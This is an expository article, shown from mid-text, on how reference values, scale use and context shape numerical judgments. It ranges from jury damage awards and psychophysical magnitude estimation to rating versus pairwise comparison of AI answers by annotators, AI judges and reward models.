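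Low reference awards lowered people's awards, and a follow-up experiment found that high ones raised them. In the main experiment, references that were close together influenced awards more than widely scattered ones. Yet Bavli and Mozer found that even misleading guidance made awards more accurate. They treated the typical unguided award as correct and squared each award's distance from it, which gives great weight to extreme awards. If the correct award is $1 million, an award of $100,000 is off by $0.9 million and an award of $10 million is off by $9 million, so the larger award counts 100 times as much after squaring. Guidance cut the share of punitive awards above $50 million from 5.2 to 0.9 per cent.

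The researchers found similar improvements when they limited extreme awards more strictly and did not square the errors. This is good evidence that reference awards prevent extreme verdicts, but weaker evidence that the remaining awards are at the right level, because the definition of accuracy assumes that jurors without guidance are right on average.

A reference number can influence jurors even when nothing supports it. In the lung disease trial, Diamond and colleagues had the plaintiff ask some jurors for $250,000 for pain and suffering, without any evidence for that sum. The median award stayed at $100,000, but the average fell from $225,674 to $149,345, even with awards above $1 million counted as $1 million. They also describe an experiment by James Zuehl in which plaintiffs asked for $10,000, $75,000 or $150,000. The average jury awards were $18,000, $62,800 and $101,400.

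Reference numbers can even make awards predictable while putting them in the wrong order. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues pointed out in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002) that in real trials compensation serves as a reference for punitive damages. Compensation is typically larger in commercial fraud cases than in injury cases, so punitive damages tend to be larger too, regardless of how outrageous the conduct was. But most people who judged a fraud and a child's injury together punished the injury more heavily.

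Someone also has to decide which cases are similar enough to use. Diamond and colleagues ask whether the reference cases for a broken right arm should include every such injury, only those of people over 65, or only those of right-handed people. They suggest that each side's lawyers could propose cases and challenge the other side's, as they already do with comparable properties in tax appeals.

### Turning ratings into dollars

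Sunstein and colleagues proposed a formula, based on data from the whole population, to convert a jury's judgment into an award. The jury could either rate the case or rank it among preselected examples. The researchers called this "predictable populism" because the award would reflect the population's views rather than those of 12 possibly unrepresentative people.

They tested conversion on the Texas data by estimating the population's award from the answers of 12 people. One estimate used 12 dollar awards. The other converted 12 punishment ratings to dollars, using a curve fitted to the whole sample. Conversion gave the smaller error in 25 of the 28 cases, and the median ratio of the dollar-award error to the conversion error was 2.18.

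One of the cases concerned Joan, a five-year-old who swallowed many allergy pills because the bottle had a faulty safety cap. The error was $913,481 with dollar awards, about 2.3 times the $402,414 error with converted ratings. Conversion helps because the average rating is nearly the same in each new group of 12, and the same curve converts every average into dollars. When people answer in dollars directly, they use different scales, and the mixture varies from group to group. An error of $400,000 is still substantial, and the curve might fit new cases less well than the ones used to draw it.

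The test measured distance from what the population would award, which may not be the right award. The population's award also depends on whether researchers ask individuals or juries. In the Phoenix version of Joan's case, individuals and juries gave similar average ratings (5.15 and 5.28), but the median award was $1 million for individuals and $4 million for juries. A curve fitted to individual awards would therefore give a much lower award than one fitted to jury awards.

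The choice between medians and averages matters just as much. Phoenix juries that chose a rating of 4 had a median award of $825,000 and an average award of $3.4 million. The median fell slightly between ratings of 6 and 7, then rose to $15 million at 8. Anyone drawing a curve for courts would have to smooth out that dip, which presumably reflects the small number of juries, and decide how much the last point on the scale should add to the award. They would also need to account for company size, which affected the Texas jurors' awards but not their punishment ratings.

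Schkade and colleagues describe an alternative in which experts set the curve by judging what each sum would do to a particular company. This could connect the award to deterrence, but it would give the experts much of the power that juries now have. Either method would greatly reduce the differences between juries' awards, because two juries with the same rating would impose the same penalty on the same company. Lawmakers would still have to decide what the penalty is meant to achieve.

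### The same remedies for annotators

These experiments tested jurors, so their lessons for AI training are inferences. Annotators who disagree about a chatbot's answer can meet and settle on one score, as a jury does. A scale from 1 to 5 limits how high that score can go, while a dollar award can keep rising. But if annotators behave like the Phoenix jurors, meetings will raise the scores of good answers and lower those of poor ones, which widens the gaps that a reward model learns from even if nobody has noticed anything new. A meeting also replaces several independent opinions with one, but developers can keep the originals by recording each annotator's score beforehand, as Schkade and colleagues did with their jurors.

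Example answers with fixed scores would work like reference awards. Suppose the instructions give a mediocre example 4 out of 5. Annotators who would otherwise have chosen 3 may give similar answers 4, which would improve agreement even if 4 was a poor choice. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the examples have the right scores. Developers could give different examples to randomly chosen groups of annotators, as Bavli and Mozer did with reference awards, and measure how much the scores differ.

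Developers could also fit a curve that converts ratings into rewards. Its shape could determine which model earns the higher average reward, as the spacing of the numbers did for raters A and C in the earlier example. Corrections for scale use, such as the Rasch model and *PEBS*, cannot establish how much an excellent answer should count against a bad one, so developers would need other evidence, such as what good and bad answers are worth to the people who use them.

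## Loudness and weight judged with and without a reference

The idea that jurors scale without a modulus (a fixed reference value) comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what people perceive. Experimenters can measure the sound pressure of a tone or the weight of an object, but not how much punishment a company deserves. They can then plot people's ratings against the physical measurements to see whether people's scales differ only in unit, as the jury papers assume, or also in spacing.

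### Magnitude estimation and the power law

Stevens developed the main method, magnitude estimation, in the 1950s. In its original form, listeners hear tones in random order and give each one a number in proportion to its loudness, with a reference tone as the modulus. The researcher averages the answers for each tone and compares the averages with the tones' physical intensity. Stevens found that they roughly follow a power law:

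number = unit × intensity^exponent

The power law has the same form as the earlier formula for a rating, with physical intensity in place of quality and no error term. *Consistency of individual exponents in cross-modal matching* (Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian, 1983) gives typical exponents of about 0.6 for loudness and 2.2 for the felt strength of an electric current. If a listener calls a tone 10 and its sound pressure then rises tenfold, the power law predicts an answer of 10 × 10^0.6, or about 40, so loudness grows more slowly than pressure. Doubling an electric current multiplies the number by 2^2.2, or about 4.6, so its felt strength grows faster than the current. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line, with the unit setting its height and the exponent as its slope.

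*Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents* (Fagot and Pokorny, 1989) explains that Stevens later dropped the reference because he worried about its effect on the exponent. If listeners without a reference differ only in the unit they use, their lines have different heights but the same slope.

### Different people, different exponents

The slopes differ too. In loudness data that the psychologist William McGill published in 1960, the exponents of individual listeners ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. If physical intensity rises a hundredfold, a listener with an exponent of 0.05 gives a number about a quarter larger, while one with an exponent of 0.35 gives a number five times as large.

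Judgments of weight vary as much. Fagot and Pokorny asked 12 people to judge nine weights from 75 to 500 grams without a reference, and their exponents ranged from 0.55 to 1.75. The lowest exponent implies that the heaviest weight is rated about 3 times as heavy as the lightest, and the highest implies about 28 times. Changing the unit of either person's ratings would not change these ratios.

Chance error explains only a small part of this variation. In a study by Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian, 120 students judged seven tones, and their exponents had a standard deviation of 0.16. The typical standard error of one student's exponent was 0.06, which would account for about a seventh of the variance.

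If each person's exponent were stable, an analyst could estimate it once and use it to correct all of that person's later ratings. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian tested this stability by asking people to judge the same items in two sessions and correlating their exponents from the two.

| Judgment | Time between sessions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Line length | A few minutes | 0.36 |
| Line length | About an hour | 0.55 |
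| Line length | One day | 0.35 |
| Line length | One week | 0.09 |
| Loudness, no reference | Up to one week | About 0.65 |
| Loudness, reference number changed | None | 0.11 |

For line length, a student's exponent barely predicted the same student's exponent a week later. For loudness, the exponents seemed stable, and another researcher found a similar correlation after 11 weeks. But listeners might have remembered which numbers they gave to quiet and loud tones. To prevent this, the researchers gave the first tone in each series a number and changed that number between series. Listeners could still repeat the same ratios, but not the same numbers. The correlation fell to 0.11 even with no delay.

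Some listeners were apparently not judging ratios. At least five seem to have added a fixed step for each louder tone, whatever the reference number. Adding 1 seven times raises 5 to 12, an increase of 140 per cent, but raises 50 to 57, an increase of only 14 per cent. The same habit therefore produces a much lower exponent when the reference number is large. About six other listeners reused many of their earlier numbers multiplied by 10 or 100. Leaving out both groups did not raise the correlation.

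Changing the reference number also spread the exponents more widely, which by itself can lower a correlation. After allowing for this, the researchers found a correlation of 0.32, which they squared to conclude that lasting differences between people explain less than 10 per cent of the variation. However, a correlation between two measurements of the same people estimates the lasting share directly, without squaring, just as the share of variation explained by a case gave the correlation between two jurors. On that reading, nearly a third of the variation lasts, although most still disappears once people cannot repeat their old numbers.

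### How a reference changes the exponent

A reference gives everyone the same unit, but it also affects the spacing of their answers. In another part of their experiment, Fagot and Pokorny played pairs of tones, called one tone 100, and asked the same 12 people to judge the loudness of the other in proportion. The reference tone was quiet, medium or loud.

| Reference tone | Average exponent | Average exponent after correction |
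|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Middling | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Loud | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Their correction assumes that a reference multiplies a listener's ratios by one constant factor for louder tones and another for softer ones. Suppose two tones are really 2 and 4 times as loud as the reference and the factor is 1.5, so the listener answers 3 and 6. Dividing 6 by 3 cancels the factor and gives 2, the correct ratio between the tones. The corrected exponents are nearly equal, but Fagot and Pokorny estimated the factors from the same answers they corrected, which makes such close agreement easier to get.

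After the correction, differences between people still accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in exponents. All of these loudness judgments came from one session, so the result suggests that a person's exponent can be fairly steady for an hour or so. It does not contradict the low correlations found a week apart.

The exponents still varied without a reference. The average loudness exponent was 0.38 for the three quietest tones, 0.35 for the middle three and 0.57 for the loudest three. Either the other tones in the series influenced the answers, or no single power law fits the whole range.

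### A natural scale for sensations

In *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, Zwislocki and Goodman (1980) proposed that people already associate particular numbers with particular degrees of sensation, and that a reference pulls them away from this natural scale. They cited an experiment Stevens published in 1956, in which sixteen listeners judged loudness twice, first with a 30-decibel reference tone assigned the number 1 and then with a 120-decibel reference tone assigned 100. Near each reference, the listeners' answers kept to the ratios it implied. Further away, both sets of answers moved towards the same line, close to the one that listeners produce without a reference.

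In their own experiments, Zwislocki and Goodman gave no reference and asked people to match the size of a number to the loudness of a tone. One group heard tones from 6 to 54 decibels above the threshold of hearing, and another heard tones from 30 to 78. The two groups gave almost the same numbers to the tones they both heard. They should have given different numbers if people just spread a favourite range of numbers over whatever they hear.

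Twelve children aged five and six also judged the length of lines. Adults gave the shortest lines fractions, but the children knew no fractions and no numbers above 99. They used about the same unit as the adults and called all the shortest lines 1, although they could have avoided the need for fractions by using larger numbers throughout. Zwislocki and Goodman thought the scale might come from counting objects, which children learn before they think of numbers as abstractions.

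The averages of groups of about ten people agreed to within a factor of about two, but the units individuals used varied more than tenfold. These units had a geometric standard deviation of about 7, so a person one standard deviation above the typical unit uses numbers seven times as high. If people draw their units at random from such a distribution, the averages of ten people have a geometric standard deviation of 7^(1/√10), or about 1.9. Averaging is therefore enough to explain why the groups agreed so closely. Zwislocki and Goodman themselves wrote that if people use absolute scales, those scales are private and differ between people.

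Later experiments cast doubt on even these private scales. Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984), in *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, describe an experiment by Mellers in which people chose their own reference and unit. When the spacing of the set changed, people gave the same items quite different numbers, and the ratios between the numbers changed too. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, asked people to judge triangles with areas from 1.5 to 3,072 square centimetres and also concluded that "absolute" estimates are relative.

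### From sensation to number

Two people's exponents may differ because the tones sound different to them or because they use numbers differently. Curtis, Attneave and Harrington, in *A test of a two-stage model of magnitude judgment*, separated these possibilities with lifted weights. In their model, a weight produces a sensation, which the person then turns into a number:

sensation = weight^k

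number = a × sensation^m

Combining the two gives number = a × weight^(km), so judgments of single weights reveal only the product of k and m. An exponent of 0.6 could mean k = 0.6 and m = 1, or k = 0.4 and m = 1.5. Judgments of the difference between two weights can distinguish these cases, because the person subtracts one sensation from the other before choosing a number:

number = a × (heavier weight^k − lighter weight^k)^m

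Ten students lifted eight weights from 10 to 310 grams. Without a reference, they judged the difference between the weights in every possible pair, and then the heaviness of each weight alone. The pooled judgments of differences gave k = 0.645 and m = 1.141. The product of k and m predicts an exponent of 0.736 for single weights, and the observed exponent was 0.746. The table shows the results for four of the students.

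| Student | k (weight to sensation) | m (sensation to number) | Predicted exponent, k × m | Observed exponent for single weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L. K. | 0.494 | 0.714 | 0.353 | 0.392 |
| K. J. | 0.652 | 0.917 | 0.598 | 0.600 |
| C. F. | 0.477 | 1.919 | 0.915 | 0.904 |
| B. R. | 0.785 | 1.402 | 1.101 | 1.043 |

L. K. and C. F. have nearly the same k, so under the model the weights felt much the same to both. C. F.'s exponent for single weights is still more than twice L. K.'s, because the two students turned sensations into numbers differently. Across all ten students, the standard deviation was 0.353 for m and 0.104 for k.

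Curtis and colleagues also estimated m by dividing each student's exponent for single weights by k. These estimates correlated at 0.96 with the ones from the judgments of differences. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates depend on the same k, so an error that makes k too low tends to make both too high. The researchers also left out four earlier participants, who had received slightly different instructions and whose values of k ran from 0.296 to 1.002. Including them would have made people's sensations look much less alike.

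An experiment by Rule and Markley, described by Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian, also suggests that people differ mainly in how they answer. Participants judged the area of circles and the number of dots in a pattern, sometimes with numbers and sometimes by squeezing a handgrip. Their exponents for circles and dots correlated at about 0.8 when they answered in the same way for both. When the way of answering changed, the correlations were between about −0.1 and 0.3. Teghtsoonian and Teghtsoonian caution that here too, participants might have been repeating earlier answers.

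### One order for "ratios" and "differences"

Category ratings and magnitude estimates of the same items usually agree on order, but plotting one against the other gives a curve instead of a straight line. Stevens attributed the curve to bias in the category ratings. Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, argued that magnitude estimates reflect how intense a sensation is, while category ratings reflect how dissimilar sensations are.

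In *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, Birnbaum (1980) defended a simpler explanation, which Warren Torgerson had suggested in 1961. On this view, people compare two sensations only by judging the difference between them. If the experimenter asks for a ratio, they make the same comparison and report it with different numbers.

To test this, an experimenter has to vary both items in a pair. Suppose one pair of sensations has strengths 4 and 1 and another has strengths 7 and 3. The first pair has the larger ratio (4 against about 2.3), but the second has the larger difference (4 against 3). Anyone who can judge both should therefore rank the first pair higher when judging ratios and the second higher when judging differences. Early experiments compared every item with the same reference, so ratios and differences always gave the same order.

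Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments that varied both items in each pair, covering weight, loudness, pitch, the darkness of dot patterns and grey papers, the likeableness of adjectives, and how far east or west American cities lie. In all nine, judgments of "ratios" and "differences" put the pairs in nearly the same order. A theory that people use separate operations for the two tasks fitted the data well only if the function converting sensations into numbers had an exponent above 3, whereas studies of how people perceive numbers implied about 1.3 to 1.6.

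Judging differences makes sense when a scale has no natural zero. Nobody can say how many times as far east Philadelphia is as San Francisco without choosing a starting line, but participants answered such questions anyway. The instructions gave them example numbers, typically 100 for two equal items, 200 for "twice", 400 for "four times" and 800 for "eight times". A person who perceives differences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps can report them as 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a rating scale and as 100, 200, 400 and 800 on the "ratio" scale. The ratings then rise by equal steps while the "ratios" double each time, which produces the curve.

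If this is right, different examples should lead to different numbers. In two experiments with the same grey papers, the largest average "ratio" was 531 when the examples went up to 400 and 735 when they went up to 800.

Rule, Curtis and Mullin reported in 1981 that people order "ratios" and "differences" of weight differently. Their study had given each group a single reference weight for the "ratios". Mellers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same weights, but had each of 24 people judge all 64 pairings. Twenty-one of them put the "ratios" and "differences" in essentially the same order. One of the other three had decided that there were exactly eight weights, numbered them 1 to 8 and calculated his answers.

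Changing the examples altered the size of the answers but not their order. For the most extreme pair, 290 grams and 20 grams, the average "ratio" was 11 when the examples went up to 4 and 25 when they went up to 32. This became a serious problem when Mellers and colleagues compared separate groups. People whose examples went up to 4 judged 290 grams to be 5.6 times as heavy as 56 grams. Another group, whose examples went up to 32, judged 290 grams to be 11.7 times as heavy as 84 grams. Together, these answers imply that 84 grams is lighter than 56 grams.

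People can judge ratios in some circumstances. Birnbaum cites research in which people seemed to use separate operations for "ratios" and "differences" of length, and he found that they can judge the ratio of one difference to another. A difference has a natural zero because identical items do not differ. But an answer scale with a true zero, such as dollars, does not guarantee that the underlying judgments have one.

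### Twice, three times and six times as loud

If listeners use "twice", "three times" and "six times" as ordinary numbers, making a tone twice as loud and then tripling the result should produce the same tone as making it six times as loud in one step. The mathematical psychologist Louis Narens turned this into a formal test in 1996. His theory also requires that doubling and tripling produce the same tone in either order. If only this second condition holds, people have a consistent scale of loudness, but the numbers they use for ratios do not have their usual values.

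Ten listeners in Regensburg, including the two experimenters, took such a test by adjusting tones themselves. Whether they doubled or tripled the loudness first made no significant difference in 17 of 19 comparisons. But in 16 of those 17, the tone they reached in two steps differed significantly from the one they set directly as six times as loud. The two-step tone was usually higher in level, by about 5 decibels on average, and even exceeded the tone they set as seven times as loud.

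Neither a different exponent nor a simple version of Birnbaum's theory can explain this. If "twice" really means 2^c, "three times" means 3^c and "six times" means 6^c, doubling and then tripling still gives 6^c. The same holds if people judge differences and each doubling of the number stands for an equal step. A more ordinary explanation is that listeners overshoot whenever they adjust a tone, so they overshoot twice when they make two adjustments. Either way, "six times as loud" is not a reliable measurement of six times the loudness.

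### Category ratings depend on the rest of the set

A bounded category scale avoids arbitrary units, since everyone uses the same lowest and highest points. But people tend to spread their ratings according to the items they have seen. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes this with range–frequency theory, in which a rating depends on where an item lies between the extremes of the set and on how many items lie below it:

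J = w × range position + (1 − w) × rank position

The range position is 0 for the lowest item, 1 for the highest, and 0.5 for an item halfway between them in quality. The rank position also runs from 0 to 1 but depends only on order, so the middle item of five has a rank position of 0.5. The weight w measures how much the range matters compared with rank.

Suppose that w = 0.5 and that an item of quality 5 appears in two different sets.

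| Qualities in the set | Range position of item 5 | Rank position of item 5 | J | Rating from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 4.75 |
| 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 3.25 |

The item is halfway between the worst and the best in both sets, but it outranks three of the four other items in the first set and only one in the second. Multiplying J by 6 and adding 1 converts it to the seven-point scale, where the item gets 4.75 in the first set and 3.25 in the second.

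The order within each set is correct, but an analyst who pools the ratings from both sets can get the wrong order. If the second set contained an item of quality 6 instead of 5, its rating would be about 3.6, below the 4.75 that the item of quality 5 gets in the first set. This happens even if the same person rates both sets without error.

Subtracting each set's average makes the problem worse. The average ratings are about 3.6 for the first set and 4.4 for the second, so item 5 ends up 1.1 points above average in the first and 1.1 below in the second. The gap between its two ratings grows from 1.5 points to 2.25, because the second set is better and subtracting the averages removes that difference.

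The effect of rank may depend on what people are judging. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* argues that a 2021 study of pay lacked the statistical power to rule out an effect of rank, and cites strong evidence for such effects in related areas.

### Choosing a correction

When people answer without a shared reference, their individual units vary so much that correcting for them is usually worthwhile. Dividing each person's numbers by that person's average is enough only if people have similar exponents and either judged the same items or received them at random.

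A separate exponent for each person can correct the spacing if it comes from the same session and the same kind of answer. The line-length results suggest not reusing an exponent from a week earlier, and the loudness results suggest not reusing one after the reference number has changed. If people had different references, an analyst can follow Fagot and Pokorny and compare only ratios between answers that share a reference. Mellers and colleagues' results also suggest keeping the examples in the instructions the same.

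When raters are asked for ratios, it is reasonable to take logarithms of their answers, because in Birnbaum's data the logarithms of "ratios" agreed well with ratings of differences. The analyst can then compare the gaps between items, but the evidence does not support reading "four times as good" literally.

Range–frequency effects call for a different design, such as showing all raters the same set or including some of the same items in every set. The shared items should not all be extremes. In the example, items 1 and 9 get ratings of 1 and 7 in both sets, so only the rating of item 5 shows the effect of context. This also matters if one annotator sees mostly poor chatbot answers and another sees mostly good ones.

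Training can also make people's numbers more alike. Boring (2004), in *Cognition and Psychological Scaling*, studied constrained scaling, which trains people to express their judgments on a common numerical scale. When people judged the brightness of colours, their answers varied less than with ordinary magnitude estimation, and the scale they learned carried over from one sense to another. The range of items still influenced their answers. The method is most useful for getting people to use numbers in the same way, since whoever designs the training also chooses the spacing of the scale.

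## The same AI answers, rated singly and compared in pairs

An annotator choosing the better of two answers needs no numerical scale, so differences in unit or spacing cannot affect the choice. If ratings and choices express the same opinion, the answer with the higher rating should also win the comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on answers from a language model and found that ratings and choices conflicted for most pairs.

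### 500 pairs in two formats

The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. They selected 500 pairs, each with two answers to the same instruction. Thirteen crowd workers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the same answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which asked them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

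Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their judgments. They then converted the ratings to an order, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, also judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats.

| Outcome for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
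| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats therefore disagreed on 59.4 per cent of pairs for people and 58 per cent for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction gives these figures the other way round.) In most of these disagreements, only one format produced a tie. Such cases made up 45 per cent of all pairs for people and 49 per cent for GPT-3.5. Reversals, where the formats picked opposite winners, were much rarer. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34 per cent of cases for people and 38 per cent for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

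Some of the ties come from the method. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, they averaged three people's ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, as the many ties suggest, ratings of 5, 5 and 6 would tie with ratings of 4, 5 and 5. In the comparison format, GPT-3.5 could not declare a tie, so the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. These ties therefore reflect sensitivity to position and don't show that it judged the answers equally good.

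### How much disagreement is noise

Different people rated and compared the answers, so some disagreement would have occurred even if the format had no effect. To measure how much people disagree when they all make comparisons, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's choice against the majority of three others. They gave half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7 per cent agreement. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table have 63.1 per cent agreement (40.6 per cent plus half of 45 per cent).

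The two formats thus agreed about as well as one annotator agreed with three others in a single format. Format may still have had an effect, because the combined verdicts of three people should be steadier than one person's, so two panels that both made comparisons would probably have agreed more than 62.7 per cent of the time. But the headline figure of nearly 60 per cent greatly overstates that effect.

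People also contradict their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants repeated 75 comparisons in a second session. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent if they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent if they had called it "slightly better". The two groups in the 2023 study picked the same winner in 66 per cent of the pairs where both picked one. The studies used different tasks, so the similar figures may be a coincidence, but reversals between formats still need to be compared with how often people reverse their judgments within one format.

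The same model, GPT-3.5, judged in both formats with its randomness set to zero, so differences between annotators cannot explain its results. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons also disagreed on 50 per cent of pairs. The format does seem to matter for AI judges (language models that evaluate other models' output), although their sensitivity to the order of the answers contributes to the disagreement.

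### Seeing the other answer

Annotators who compare answers see two at once and give a choice instead of a number. To separate the effects of these two differences, Bansal and colleagues collected another set of ratings from 1 to 7, with both answers in a pair shown together. The order from these ratings disagreed with the order from the single ratings in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons.

Both sets used the same scale, so the switch from numbers to choices cannot be the only source of disagreement. Seeing the second answer may have changed how annotators judged the first. The researchers did not report how many of these disagreements were ties, or how often a second round of single ratings would have disagreed with the first. Without those figures, we cannot tell from this control how much of the 58 per cent comes from seeing the answers together.

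They attribute this to annotators attending to different qualities in each format. To look for evidence, they asked separate groups to rate or compare answers to 50 instructions and explain their verdicts. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and mentioned two people once each. Both answers broke these rules. The first was short, and the second told a longer story about two people and an orange.

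Raters gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because the second broke so many rules. Yet two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of them found the first "kind of boring", and the person who preferred the first noted that neither answer contained a blank. A rater who sees only one answer can mark it down for a fault like this. When both answers share the fault, it gives no reason to choose between them, so other qualities, such as how interesting they are, can decide the comparison.

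This example shows how the explanation could work, but it doesn't establish a general pattern. Here the people making comparisons chose the denser answer and the raters penalised it, whereas the paper's abstract reports that raters favoured denser answers and people making comparisons favoured accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues also found that the two formats disagreed more often on close pairs. The human ratings of the two answers differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats picked the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. People comparing answers were also more divided over those pairs. The researchers reasoned that when two answers are about equally good, the choice depends on which quality an annotator values. But chance errors also change the winner most easily in close pairs, so this evidence fits both explanations.

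People can agree about the qualities of two answers without agreeing on which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people said one answer was more cautious and the other more direct, but five preferred the direct answer and two the cautious one. If seeing two answers together changes how much weight people give to caution or directness, the order of the answers can reverse even though nobody misjudges either quality. Range–frequency effects, by contrast, change an item's rating from one set to another but keep the order within each set.

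### Two reward models, each better on its own test

To find out whether the format matters for training, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People judged the picked answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both formats. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate compared with picking an answer at random.

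| How people evaluated the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing them in pairs | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Rating them singly | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The reward model trained on choices looked twice as effective as the other reward model when people compared answers, and slightly less effective when they rated them. The difference in the ratings was 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 instructions. The human results therefore show that the first model lost its clear advantage, but not that the other was reliably better.

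The reversal was stronger when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator and the researchers built the reward models on RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model. When GPT-3.5 rated answers singly, the reward model trained on ratings had a win rate of 47.7 per cent, against 42 per cent for the one trained on choices. When it compared answers in pairs, the reward model trained on choices led by 47.3 to 43.9 per cent. The pattern persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into choices before training, which allowed them to train both reward models with the same formula.

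GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model did best when GPT-3.5 judged answers in the same format, ratings or comparisons, that had produced the model's data. A reward model apparently learns some quirks of the format as well as what makes an answer good. Developers who train and test on comparisons could therefore see a large improvement that people who read one answer at a time would barely notice.

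### Why the jurors' order held up better

The order of the cases in the Texas jury experiment stayed largely the same whether punishment was measured in ratings or dollars. But the order of Alpaca's answers often changed depending on whether they were rated singly or compared in pairs.

This contrast is partly due to the items and the number of judges. The jurors' order came from large groups judging cases that ranged from fairly mild to very serious. Each Alpaca result used only three people's verdicts, and both answers in a pair came from the same model. Three jurors judging two similar cases would also have produced many reversals between ratings and dollar awards.

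The other difference is that annotators making comparisons saw a second answer, which raters did not. Similarly, the order of awards for the fraud and the child's injury reversed once people judged the two together. The Texas jurors, by contrast, read the same cases whether they answered with a rating or a sum of money, so only the scale changed. Replacing a rating scale with dollars mainly affects magnitude, while changing what people compare an item with can affect its order.

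### When comparisons find a better order

The 2023 results show that comparing two answers involves more than rating each one and keeping only the order, though they do not refute the usual advice to train on comparisons.

In one study of art, experts agreed more when they compared paintings in pairs than when they rated them singly. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. The experts scored brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality from 1 to 5, and began comparing the paintings in pairs two days later. Agreement between their rankings, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings.

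The experts used the rating scale very differently. One gave a 1 or a 5 in 10 per cent of ratings, and another in 81 per cent. The comparisons avoided that problem but took about 108 hours of expert time, against 7 hours for the ratings. Since the ratings always came first, familiarity with the paintings may also have made the comparisons more consistent. Comparisons within each type could not show how one type stood relative to another, so the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to place the final ranking on the 1-to-5 scale.

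AI judges choose better when they compare answers than when they rate them singly, partly because they give many answers the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. When rating answers singly, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 59.8 per cent of the pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, 3.9 per cent tied. Choosing by single scores achieved 21.1 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice, while choosing by comparison achieved 61.2 per cent.

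Many of the ties hid a usable preference. Of the pairs that tied on single scores, 3,662 had a better answer according to the reference scores. When GPT-5 compared the answers in these pairs, it picked a winner in nearly all of them and matched the reference scores 78.5 per cent of the time. Some of the ties in the 2023 ratings may also have hidden preferences.

Single scores can also tie two answers that differ in quality. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested how well five AI judges recognise appropriate use of a user's personal history, using 403 pairs of answers in which one was designed to be right. When the judges scored each answer singly from 1 to 5, they gave the right answer the higher score in 63 per cent of pairs, tied the two in 35.9 per cent and gave the wrong answer the higher score in only about 1 per cent. When they compared the two answers directly, they chose the right one in 89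 per cent of pairs. If coin tosses settled the ties, single scoring would be right about 81 per cent of the time, and the advantage of comparison would shrink from 26 points to 8.

Finer scores remove some of the conflict between formats. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores and comparisons of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, conflicted in 23.3 per cent of pairs. As in the 2023 study, a tie in only one format counted as a conflict. The researchers then asked the model for scores on a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. This reduced the conflicts to 14.9 per cent. Coarse scoring was therefore a substantial cause of the conflicts, but not the only one.

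### When comparisons find a difference that doesn't matter

A judge comparing two answers may name a winner even when neither deserves to win. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four AI judges pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The judges were supposed to consider only the formatting. They gave both answers the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of pairs when rating them singly, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent when comparing them directly.

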